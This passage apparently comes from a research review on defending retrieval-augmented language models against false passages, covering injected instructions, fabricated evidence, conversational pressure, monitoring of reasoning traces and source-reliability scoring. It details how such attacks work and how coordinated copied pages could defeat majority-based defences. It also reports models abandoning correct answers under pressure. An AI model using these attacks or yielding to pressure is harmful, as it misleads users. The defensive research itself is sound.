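*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested several of these methods on about 69,000 question-passage pairs for each of four models. The models are small and also date from 2024, so the study mainly tests the methods on new material. The table gives overall accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Question set | Direct use | Implicit prompt | Explicit prompt | Token probability correction |
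| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConFiQA | 57.0 | 53.7 | 40.0 | 55.1 |
| ConflictQA | 46.8 | 47.3 | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| ConflictBank | 69.4 | 29.3 | 22.2 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA | 57.1 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 68.8 |
| Natural Questions | 46.7 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 51.7 |

The explicit prompt lowered accuracy on every set except TriviaQA, where the model already knew 80.8% of the answers. On ConflictBank, the model got only 23.5% of the questions right with no passage, so it needed the passages, but both self-guided prompts made it less likely to use them. With the implicit prompt, it got 39.6% right in cases where only the passage led to the right answer, and 5.1% where only memory did. Those average 22.4%, while always trusting one source would average about 50%, so the model must often have given some other answer or none, rather than simply falling back on memory.

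Zhu and colleagues did better by replacing the model's stated confidence with a learned estimate. Their system, SABER, has the model write several chains of thought from memory and several from the passage. It records the model's internal activity as the model reviews each chain, and two small predictors use this to estimate whether the answer from memory and the answer from the passage are right. SABER then gives the answer that seems more likely to be right or, in a stricter mode, says "I don't know" when both seem likely to be wrong. Accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B was higher than with direct use on all five sets, by 1.4 to 28.1 points. The predictors need labelled examples and access to the model's internal activity, so most users of commercial models can't use the method.

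Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, instead changed how the model picks each word. They compared direct use with their own method, intent-guided decoding, under the same prompt, which warned the model that its context might be noisy or misleading and told it to put factual correctness first. For each next word v, the method computes three probabilities: p_user from the ordinary prompt, p_ctx from a prompt that tells the model to follow the passage, and p_mem from prompts with no passage. It then draws from

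p(v) ∝ p_user(v) × (p_ctx(v) / p_mem(v))^λ.

A positive λ pushes the answer towards the passage and a negative λ towards memory. When the passage and memory point to the same word, λ stays near zero and the model's output barely changes. When they differ, λ depends on which of the two gives the more certain answer and on what the user asked for. The method sets its initial trust in the passage to 0.9 if the user wants an answer strictly from the document, and to 0.3 if the user wants the truth. On sets of false passages it beat the warned model by up to 65.4 points, so the warning alone had left many answers wrong that the model could have got right. The starting value of 0.3 assumes that memory is usually right, so the method will do badly on a collection made up mostly of corrections.

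The instructions described in the previous section gave mixed results on models from 2025. In tests by Kanaan and colleagues, telling GPT-OSS-20B to be sceptical helped it separate genuine information from generated stories. But Lai and Huang's instruction to check passages lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by 15.6 points when the passages were true.

Newer models still need some defence. In a case study in *The Facade of Truth* (2026), fabricated evidence strengthened GPT-5's belief in a false claim and changed the advice it then gave. But prompts have less lost accuracy to recover than they did in 2024. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 70.8% of questions correctly from memory but only 15.2% when it read false passages directly. In MIST, GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth of its right answers when given misleading hints. Hints differ from passages, so the two drops are only roughly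 comparable, but a warning that adds 24 points to an older model's accuracy cannot add as much to a model that loses about ten. Some of the change probably comes from reasoning models, which often compare the evidence with their own knowledge without being told to.

### Showing the model how to check references

The methods so far deal with one passage at a time, but a search usually returns several, which can be checked against each other. *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought* (Wang, Hosseini and Feizi, 2025) uses a prompt with solved examples to show a model how to do this. The prompt numbers the passages and instructs the model to list the relevant ones, then the most reliable of those, defined as the ones that most of the others support. The model then answers from the reliable passages only. In one example, the question is which number follows 9 in a code sequence. One passage implies 11 and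 two others imply 10, so the example answer names the two that agree and gives 10.

They tested the prompt on 18 models, using the first 100 questions from each of two sets, Natural Questions and RealTime QA, which covers current events. Each question came with ten passages from Google, and the attacks corrupted the last one. Prompt injection adds an instruction to the passage that tries to override the user's. Knowledge corruption, which is closer to ordinary false evidence, inserts a made-up text that supports a wrong answer. The table cells give accuracy with the standard prompt and then with the defensive one.

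| Questions | Model | No attack | Injected instruction | False passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o | 60 → 63 | 3 → 50 | 49 → 58 |
| Natural Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 → 59 | 60 → 63 | 65 → 60 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 62 → 60 | 16 → 51 | 45 → 54 |
| RealTime QA | GPT-4o | 66 → 69 | 10 → 52 | 39 → 55 |
| RealTime QA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 → 67 | 67 → 68 | 63 → 63 |
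| RealTime QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 → 68 | 35 → 66 | 39 → 60 |

Wang and colleagues lead with GPT-4o's rise from 3% to 50%, but that result is for injected instructions. Against false passages, the average gain across all 18 models was 12.2 points, with average gains of 7.6 on Natural Questions and 16.8 on RealTime QA. Accuracy with no attack rose by 1.3 points on average, so the prompt seems to do little harm. Some models did get worse, such as Claude 3 Sonnet, which fell from 72% to 66% on Natural Questions with no attack. With 100 questions per set, though, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

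The share of responses that mention the planted answer also fell, by 12.5 points on average against false passages. But for Claude 3.5 Haiku on RealTime QA, it rose from 31% to 48%, even though accuracy also rose, from 64% to 70%. An attack counts as successful if the planted phrase appears anywhere in the response, and perhaps a model that explains its checking sometimes names the false answer to reject it.

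The prompt treats agreement with the majority as a sign of reliability. Wang and colleagues corrupted one passage in ten, so the majority was nearly always sound. But someone could plant the same false claim on enough pages to form a majority, and the prompt would then steer the model towards it, since it also includes an instruction not to use prior knowledge. The prompt can also lead the model to reject a legitimate correction. If nine old profiles name Ruiz as chief executive and one new announcement names Lang, the majority rule selects Ruiz. A majority is evidence only to the extent that the passages are independent and equally recent, and the prompt doesn't have the model check either.

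### Telling the model who published the passage

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested whether models can judge conflicting reports by who published them, as people often do, if the prompt describes each publisher. Their test set, CONFACT, has 611 claims that fact-checkers had already ruled on, turned into yes-or-no questions. They collected the top ten Google results for each question and kept only the claims for which GPT-4 found pages on both sides. For one claim, a BBC report quotes the footballer Paul Pogba denying that he had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, while an Iranian news agency reports that he had.

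For each publisher, they looked up a rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets for bias and accuracy, and placed it next to the passage. They used four prompting methods. Three add the ratings to ordinary prompts, one asking for an answer directly, one asking for reasoning first, and one telling the model to set aside unreliable passages. The fourth has the model answer from each passage separately, with its reasons, and then settle any disagreement among those answers.

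The right answer is "No" for 486 of the 611 questions, so a model that always says "No" is 79.5% accurate. Ge and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which scores the "Yes" and "No" questions separately and averages the two scores. Always saying "No" gets a macro-F1 of about 44. The table shows each of the three ordinary prompts without and then with publisher ratings. Answering from each passage separately has no exact counterpart without ratings. With ratings, it reached 76.8% accuracy on Llama-3.1 but only 66.6% on Mistral.

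| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 | Direct answer | 71.4 → 73.2 | 66.1 → 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | Reasoning first | 77.6 → 78.1 | 68.5 → 68.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | Set aside unreliable passages | 72.2 → 74.5 | 63.3 → 64.6 |
| Mistral | Direct answer | 77.6 → 79.9 | 70.8 → 73.1 |
| Mistral | Reasoning first | 75.5 → 76.9 | 71.5 → 73.9 |
| Mistral | Set aside unreliable passages | 76.1 → 73.7 | 70.7 → 69.0 |

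Ge and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but in like-for-like comparisons here the ratings add at most about 2.4 points, and they lower Mistral's score with the third prompt. On Llama-3.1, asking for reasoning without ratings raised accuracy by 6.2 points, and adding the ratings raised it by another half a point. The gains were somewhat larger on the 287 claims where human readers confirmed that the pages conflicted. On that subset, ratings with reasoning raised Mistral's macro-F1 from 68.0 to 72.4.

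Using the same ratings earlier in the process did not help more. Dropping pages from low-rated publishers left Llama-3.1's accuracy almost unchanged at 71.5%, and ranking trusted publishers higher lowered it to about 68%. Ge and colleagues suggest that a reputable page may contain little about the claim, and that a model sometimes needs the misleading page as context for refuting it.

Long descriptions of publishers also lengthen the prompt, and the researchers think this is why a third model, Qwen-2, gained least. For unrated publishers, they used descriptions that a language model wrote from web searches, but these were not clearly better than the ratings alone.

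The ratings helped people no more than they helped the models. Ge and colleagues had four language-technology researchers judge claims from the set. The researchers were right 49.5% of the time without background on the publishers and 50.3% with it.

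## Reasoning at length before answering

Reasoning models often check a passage against their own knowledge unprompted. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether developers can make a system more resistant to false evidence by choosing such a model or by raising its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons. More reasoning has made some models easier to mislead.

Longer reasoning could plausibly make a model either less or more likely to accept a false claim. For example, a model asked whether Jupiter or Saturn has the shorter day may read the false claim that Saturn turns once every nine hours. If it reasons first, it may recall that Jupiter takes just under ten hours and Saturn about ten and a half, see that the claim doesn't fit, and answer "Jupiter". But it may instead start from the false figure, recall only Jupiter's, and conclude that Saturn has the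 shorter day, which follows from those two figures. A model generates each word from all the text before it, including its own earlier steps, so it can build on a false premise as easily as on a true one. It can also settle on the false answer first and then write an argument for it.

### How a false premise spreads through the steps

In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced how misinformation spreads through a model's reasoning on 400 mathematics problems. One language model wrote correct equations for the problems, and another altered them to contain common human errors, such as a changed number or operation. Eight models then solved the problems step by step with the altered equations in the prompt. Each model's score covers only the problems it had already solved without those equations.

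Accuracy on those problems fell from 98.0% to 85.6% for GPT-4o mini and from 88.3% to 38.4% for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The starting figures are below 100% because a model's answers vary from run to run. Without further instructions, the models tried to correct the equations in only 14.5% of cases. Telling the models to correct any errors helped five of the eight. It backfired on the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, which then attempted a correction in about half of all cases and got nearly all of them wrong.

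The researchers also inserted corrections at different points in the chains of thought of three small Llama models. With the 11-billion-parameter model, an accurate correction in the first step raised accuracy from 38% to about 77%, and the same correction later in the chain helped less. With the 1-billion-parameter model, an accurate correction after the first tenth of the steps could leave accuracy lower than no correction, probably because the earlier steps already relied on the bad equation.

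Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step corrects the error. Together with the instruction to correct errors, this raised accuracy with bad equations to 95.7% and lowered accuracy without them to 95.7%. The combination improves overall accuracy if more than about 19% of problems come with bad equations, while the instruction alone does so only above about 43%. The test didn't include problems with correct equations, so it can't show whether the fine-tuned model would "correct" those as well.

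### MedMisBench

Feng and colleagues studied how reasoning goes wrong but did not vary how much a model reasoned. Zhou and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in June 2026 with MedMisBench. Its 10,932 multiple-choice questions come from five existing medical sets, which cover licensing exams, patient-care scenarios and very hard expert questions.

To build the dataset, a language model first discarded questions whose wrong options could not all be supported by plausible false claims. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a true sentence supporting the right answer and a false one supporting each wrong answer, which gave 48,889 false claims. Some invent an exception to a treatment rule or shift a numerical threshold, and others misread a symptom, reverse a relationship or exaggerate the importance of an irrelevant detail. Each is stated as fact or attributed to the patient or to an authority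 such as a guideline or hospital protocol. One cites a protocol that requires inhaled nitric oxide whenever a measure of blood oxygen falls below a certain level.

The study tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11 configurations. Mean accuracy was 71.1% with no added text and 38.0% with one false claim. On average, the false claim turned 51.5% of right answers into wrong ones. This attack success rate was 69.5% for claims framed as coming from an authority, 65.2% for claims with no source and 18.5% for claims attributed to the patient.

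A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the items. They judged that the original answer was still the best one in 84% of the items after the false claim was added, and that the claim was clearly false in 73%. So some of the apparent failures are debatable, but too few to account for a 33-point drop. The panel also rated 38.2% of the responses as wrong, based on the false claim, and potentially seriously harmful. But 84% of the responses in that sample were wrong, well above the models' error rates on the whole benchmark, so 38.2% is not an estimate of how often such harm would occur.

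The table shows what happened when the four commercial models reasoned more.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, one false claim | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | none → medium | 74.9 → 81.3 | 47.8 → 53.0 | 39.6 → 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low → medium | 70.3 → 75.6 | 43.2 → 47.5 | 42.6 → 39.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low → high | 83.1 → 83.5 | 32.6 → 29.9 | 61.7 → 65.0 |
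| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal → medium | 71.0 → 77.6 | 47.4 → 37.2 | 37.5 → 54.0 |

More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly harder to mislead and both Gemini models easier to mislead. A change in attack success rate alone doesn't establish this, because a model that reasons more gets more questions right at first, and those newly right answers may be the easiest to overturn. That doesn't explain Flash-Lite's result. It kept its right answer despite the false claim on about 44% of all questions at minimal effort but only about 36% at medium effort. If it had lost all the newly right answers and no others, the share would have stayed at about 44%.

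Breaking down the attack success rate by source shows more of what reasoning changed.

| Model | Reasoning effort | No source | Patient | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | none → medium | 53.4 → 55.1 | 10.3 → 6.0 | 54.1 → 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low → medium | 56.5 → 58.2 | 15.3 → 12.1 | 55.2 → 49.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low → high | 77.3 → 84.6 | 13.6 → 13.9 | 91.5 → 94.1 |
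| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal → medium | 41.7 → 67.7 | 14.2 → 14.0 | 55.2 → 78.8 |

After reasoning for longer, all four models became easier to mislead with claims that had no source, although the changes for GPT-5.4 and Claude are under two points. The whole benefit for these two came from claims with a named source, which they discounted more. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped them judge who was speaking more than whether the claim was true. The two Gemini models did not learn to discount named sources, and Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned about nine in ten of its right answers when a false claim had one.

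A claim can mislead a model even without an argument to support it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared the fabricated medical claims with a bare statement that a particular option was correct, using 8,627 of the same questions. GPT-5.4 at medium effort chose the wrong option on 21% of questions after a fabricated claim and on 49% after a bare statement. Two open models showed the same pattern. Attributing the statement to the patient removed nearly all of its effect on GPT-5.4.

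### True and false claims together

In a second condition, Zhou and colleagues showed each model all the sentences for a question at once, one true and the rest false. Mean accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text, and the average attack success rate fell to 18.7%. The contradictions probably help a model detect that some claims are wrong and choose the one that fits what it learned in training. Among the weaker models, the rate was still about 19% for Flash-Lite and between 32% and 52% for the three open-weight models, including MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine.

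More reasoning cut the rate from 8.0% to 4.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 9.4% to 6.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It raised the rate slightly for the Gemini models, from 6.9% to 8.0% for Pro and from 18.9% to 19.2% for Flash-Lite.

The same figures show how often the true sentence corrected a wrong answer. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 74.9% of questions right at first and kept 92.0% of those answers, so it stayed correct on 68.9% of all questions. Its accuracy in this condition was 80.4%, so the remaining 11.5 points came from the 25.1% of questions it had missed. This means it corrected about 46% of its wrong answers. The table gives the correction rate for each model.

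| Model | Wrong answers corrected, less reasoning | Wrong answers corrected, more reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 34% |

All four models corrected a smaller share of their errors when they reasoned more. Reasoning may have made them less likely to revise an answer, but the questions a model still misses after more reasoning are also likely to be harder, so its knowledge is less help in picking out the true sentence. Separating these explanations would require comparing both settings on the same missed questions.

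Checking outside sources made a much larger difference than reasoning effort. When Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a search tool on the hardest set and had it verify its sources, it lost 5 of 31 right answers to a single false claim, compared with 22 of 27 without the tool. Flash-Lite's losses fell less, from 18 of 23 to 11 of 27. These are small samples, and a search can also return false pages. Warning the model that the added text might be false also did more than extra reasoning. The warning cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate from 62.3% to 48.3% on a sample of 600 questions, but it also lowered the model's accuracy without added text from 85.3% to 81.5%.

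### Pressure in conversation

MedMisBench presents the false claim with the question, but a user can also object after the model has answered, when its reasoning is already in the context. Li, Krishnan and Padman tested nine reasoning models this way in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (February 2026), with the older GPT-4o for comparison. They asked 700 multiple-choice questions on general and academic subjects. After each right answer, they sent eight objections in random order, such as "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim that most people disagree, or a specific wrong answer.

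The consistency score adds up γ^i over every round i in which the answer was right, with γ below one half, so a mistake in one round lowers the score more than mistakes in all the later rounds combined. Eight of the nine reasoning models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, though the differences were modest. Averaged over the rounds, GPT-5.1 was right 98.9% of the time, GPT-4o 91.3% and Claude 4.5 86.3%. Claude 4.5 gave a wrong answer at least once on 347 of the 664 questions it had first got right, compared with 33 of 578 for GPT-5.1. GPT-4o differs from the reasoning models in age, size and training as well as in reasoning, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the higher scores.

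Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most effective objection, and claiming expertise was the least effective. Authority worked best in MedMisBench, but the two tests used it differently. The "expert" here only told the model that it was wrong, without giving an alternative or a reason, whereas a MedMisBench guideline supplies a rule that leads to a specific answer. The expert was also the user, and models seem to discount a person's assertions more than a document's, as they did with the patients.

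Long reasoning may also weaken the internal threshold, the rule that keeps a model's own answer when its probability is high. In the tests of reasoning models, confidence scores averaged 93.5% and hardly varied. They separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.57, close to chance and lower than for the 2024 models' answers from memory. The researchers suspect that writing a long justification raises a model's confidence. Adding confidence scores to the conversation didn't help GPT-5.1, and random scores did marginally better than real ones. However, GPT-5.1 was already right about 98.5% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

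Other reasoning models gave in to a simple denial far more often. In *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three of them questions about images, charts and diagrams, and answered every right reply with a message such as "No, that's incorrect. Please verify your answer." Average accuracy fell by 25.6 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, 26.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 28.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the models gave up between 35% and 42% of their right answers. On one geometry question, all three correctly read a radius of 5 from the figure, then changed it to 4 after the denial and wrote new reasoning to support it.

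The researchers built GaslightingBench-R from 1,025 of these questions, chosen partly because the models had abandoned correct answers on them. Accuracy on the benchmark falls by more than 53 points, so this drop reflects the worst cases rather than how often a model gives in. They tested only reasoning models, so they couldn't tell whether reasoning made the problem better or worse.

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoFa, a set of 1,952 factual questions, each with about ten fallacious arguments for a wrong answer. A model is shown an argument only if it first answers the question correctly and then doesn't accept the false claim when it is stated without an argument. It passes if it still avoids the wrong answer after up to three arguments of the same type. On one of the four question sets, asking GPT-4, an older model, for a chain of thought raised its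 pass rate for most fallacies by 7 to 13 points. The largest gain, 13.2 points, was against the straw man, which distorts an opponent's position to refute it.

With chain of thought, GPT-4's pass rate against appeals to authority fell by 1.9 points. The set has at most 488 questions, so this is a drop of no more than nine, and chain of thought probably made no difference. That is still a poor result, because GPT-4 resisted only 39.2% of these appeals without chain of thought, well below its average of 70.9% for all ten fallacies.

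### Whether the reasoning shows why the answer changed

Someone overseeing a model might hope to read its reasoning and notice when a false claim is influencing the answer. Whether this works depends on the reasoning's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, ran a test in May 2026 with 200 questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, each paired with a false document. On the obscure questions, one prompt presented the document as a source the user had found, and another told the model to answer from its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under the two prompts. The study compared the two chains of thought with a similarity score, after removing phrases that refer to the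 document or to the model's own knowledge.

The chains that led to opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for chains that led to the same answer and 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one pair, a false document called Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese comet hunter, a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both times that he was an astronomer who had discovered a famous comet and also taught guitar, but it partly accepted that he was a politician in one answer and rejected this in the other. A reader who checks whether the argument looks informed will therefore learn little about why the model chose its answer. The overlap doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful, though, since facts about a person stay the same whatever the model decides, and a single sentence can determine the answer.

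The model's confidence rating was slightly more useful. On obscure questions, models that reported lower confidence were more likely to follow the false document, but the ratings accounted for only about 2% of the variation in whether the model knew the fact.

Two of the models ran both with and without extended thinking, which made little difference to any of these results. Across all the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false document 262 times with thinking and 284 without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 298 times with thinking and 286 without. These differences are too small to mean much alone, but they go in the same directions as in MedMisBench.

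Reasoning models mention a false claim more often in their internal reasoning than in the answer the user sees. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a judge model check both for such mentions on 1,153 questions. It found them in 81% to 98% of reasoning traces, depending on the model and the kind of claim, but in 7% to 90% of visible answers. Models mentioned bare statements of the wrong answer least often and were misled by them most. When GPT-5.4 did not mention such a statement in its visible answer, it had adopted the wrong option 61% of the time.

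They also found that, at a 5% false-positive rate, a language model monitoring an open model's full reasoning, with guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the misled answers. It caught at most 32% from the visible answers alone. Commercial providers usually withhold the full reasoning, so most users would have only the visible answers to check.

To find out when a false claim takes effect, Linzmayer and Elhadad collected 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had adopted the false answer without mentioning the claim. They cut each trace at various points, gave the model each partial trace with the same question but without the false claim, and had it finish the reasoning 30 times. If the model still reached the false answer, the influence must have come from the partial reasoning. The false answer became more likely than not about a third of the way through the trace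 when the claim was fabricated medical evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it was a bare statement of the answer.

This fits the two ways reasoning could do harm. False evidence seems to enter the reasoning early and shape what follows, as the bad equations did, while a bare assertion seems to affect the conclusion at the end. However, the test covers only one small model and does not compare the results with undisturbed reasoning, where a model may also commit to its answer late.

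### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how much knowledge the models could draw on when reasoning. In MedMisBench, the models scored 79.5% on one set of exam questions without added text, and lost 46% of their right answers when false claims were added. They lost 58% on expert questions, where they had scored 48.7%, and 75% on the hardest set, where they had scored 21.3%. A chain of thought can only bring up contrary facts that the model has learned, and Li and colleagues used questions easy enough for all nine models to score above 82%. But knowledge explains little about the differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort scored highest in MedMisBench without false claims and was among the easiest to mislead.

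Source framing explains more. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 most where claims came with a named source, and in both MedMisBench and LoFa the models had particular trouble with claims that appealed to formal authority. Perhaps training teaches models to treat guidelines and protocols as binding, because in most real documents they are. If so, longer reasoning would only make a model apply a fake rule more carefully. This weakness doesn't show up in studies that use objections from an ordinary user, and studies that use forged protocols overstate how easily the same model would be misled in a chat.

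The timing of the false claim may matter too. A model that has already worked out an answer has its own argument in the context when an objection comes, which might help it hold firm. In a RAG system, the false passage usually comes before the answer. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because models often gave in on the image questions in GaslightingBench-R, where the objection also came after the answer. None of these studies gave the same model the same false claim both before and after its first answer, which would be the clearest test.

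### True corrections and the cost in tokens

The tests in Li and colleagues, GaslightingBench-R and LoFa all start from correct answers and push the model to change them, so they don't measure whether a model accepts true corrections. MedMisBench has no condition with only a true claim, but its mixed condition gives the indirect evidence described above.

Linzmayer and Elhadad did add true claims. All three of their models then chose the right option on more than 88% of questions, whether the claim was evidence or a bare statement. The smallest model had got 47% right without the added claims, so it must have corrected at least three quarters of its errors. This is encouraging, but the same models also accepted many false claims. The study also did not vary reasoning effort, so it can't show whether more reasoning makes a model better at telling true claims from false ones or just more likely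 to reject any claim.

Two other benchmarks touch on acceptance. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from their context and apply it. Higher reasoning effort improved GPT-5.1 slightly in most categories. *In-context Learning with Jurisdiction in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models worked examples of a false rule, presented for instance as someone's personal theory, then asked a question about the real world. Across Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on tasks with valid examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the share of answers that were true of the real world fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. That share was only 55.1% for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of the other answers may come from a reasonable guess that the user wants the pattern continued.

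Reasoning also takes time and costs money, because providers generally charge for the tokens (word fragments) in the chain of thought, including tokens the user never sees. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 got 5.2 more questions right per 100 when each came with a false claim. MedMisBench's comparisons of effort don't include token counts, but if medium effort added 1,000 tokens to each answer, each additional right answer would take about 19,000 tokens. Without false claims, the model gained 6.4 per 100, so the developer would be paying almost entirely for better general accuracy, with little added resistance to false claims. With Flash-Lite, the extra tokens would come with 10 fewer right answers per 100 when false claims are present.

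The only direct figures on diminishing returns come from a different task. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models recognise a harmful request whose parts are scattered through a long text. The rate of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium effort and 80.4% at high effort, which more than doubled the length of the reasoning. In that task, the model can see the danger once it combines the parts. Extra reasoning may help less with a false claim that fits everything else in the context, because there is no such clue to find.

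## Scoring how far each source can be trusted

Longer reasoning helps little when a model knows nothing about the subject. A credibility score for the passage or its publisher, assigned before the model answers, gives the model another basis for judgment. The developer can drop low-scoring passages or show the model the score as a label. Both uses fail if the score is wrong, and each scoring method has its own typical errors.

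### Rules based on metadata

The cheapest scores use facts that come with a page, such as its date and publisher. Pan and colleagues combine these with relevance. They rate a passage's relevance R as high, medium or low, which can be written as 3, 2 and 1. T is the time between the page's publication and the question, and S is the reliability of the source on the same three levels. Then

relevance after ageing = max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1)

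credibility = min(relevance after ageing, S).

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so a passage loses one level for each full threshold period that has passed. Taking the minimum means that a passage scores well only if it is both recent and from a good publisher. To set the threshold for each question, a language model estimates how long news on that question stays current, choosing from five options between one week and six months, and the system takes a vote over three attempts.

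Suppose the question is who runs Norvane Pumps, and the model chooses a period of six months. A two-year-old profile in a respected trade magazine names Ruiz, so R = 3 and S = 3. Four full periods have passed, and 3 − 4 = −1, which the formula raises to 1. The profile's credibility is therefore min(1, 3) = 1, the lowest level. The company's announcement of Lang's appointment is eight months old and has lost one level, so it scores min(2, 3) = 2 and ranks above the profile.

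The same rule scores pages about unchanging facts too low. Because six months is the longest option, every page at least a year old falls to the lowest level. An observatory's five-year-old page on Jupiter's rotation would score 1, the same as a forgery on an unknown website. Pan and colleagues applied the age penalty only to questions about recent events, but a general system would first have to identify which questions need it.

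Labelling errors can lower accuracy considerably. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to use such labels, then compared labels from a retriever with perfect ones, which marked the passages containing the needed evidence as high and all others as low. Perfect labels raised accuracy by an average of 14.4 points on three question sets, and from 34.0% to 62.6% on one of them. These were errors in judging relevance, though, not trustworthiness. For models without this fine-tuning, replacing the three levels with scores from 0 to 9 lowered accuracy in 12 of 16 comparisons.

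The formula also takes S as given. For their test on misinformation, Pan and colleagues had language models write the fake articles and gave those articles low reliability, so S was correct by construction. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) similarly multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source. Precision among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72 on 120 health documents, but the documents' metadata made the weak sources easy to identify.

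### Cross-checking sources against one another

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability without any human fact-checking. Their system, RA-RAG, borrows a method for combining the labels of crowd workers of unknown skill. Before anyone uses the system, it works through these steps:

1. Write test questions from the documents. A page that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks, for example, yields the question "What causes COVID-19?"
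2. Have the model answer each question from one source at a time. A checking program replaces any answer that the source's passages don't support with "I don't know", and another groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. Give every source a weight of 1. For each question, treat the answer with the most total weight as the truth for now.
4. Compute each source's reliability w, the share of its answers that match these provisional truths. Questions on which it had no answer don't count.
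5. Set the source's new weight to v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeat from step 3 until the weights settle.

The last formula gives zero weight to a source that matches the provisional truth one time in N, about as often as it would by guessing among N answers.

To answer a question, RA-RAG goes through the sources from the most reliable down, skips those with nothing relevant, and stops once four have answered. It then takes a vote weighted by reliability. For example, one question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018, and one gave the correct answer, November 2017. The two wrong sources had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them weights of 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together. The source with the correct answer had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of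 4.34, so its answer won.

With 1,000 sources, stopping after four answers cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on nine artificial sources. Some gave true information 90% of the time and the others, the adversaries, 10% of the time. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions as the number of adversaries rises.

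| Method | 1 adversary | 4 adversaries | 5 adversaries | 7 adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 29.4 |
| One vote per source | 74.0 | 63.4 | 55.7 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 69.6 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| Weights from true reliability | 74.5 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG does almost as well as a system that knows the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources mostly give false answers. This is possible because of how Hwang and colleagues built the sources. Each source covers 60% of the questions, and when it gives a false answer, it picks one of nine prepared wrong answers at random. With seven adversarial sources, a question gets on average 1.5 true answers and 3.9 false ones, 3.8 of them from the adversarial sources. Each of the nine wrong answers is therefore given only about 0.4 times on average, so the true answer usually has the most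 support.

If the seven adversaries copied one another, their 3.8 votes would all go to the same falsehood, against 1.5 for the truth. Step 3 would then treat the falsehood as the truth, and step 4 would rate the copiers as reliable and the two honest sources as unreliable. Each repetition would strengthen the error. Hwang and colleagues generated every source independently, so their tests don't cover this case. Copying is common on the real web even without a forger, because many sites reprint the same agency story or press release.

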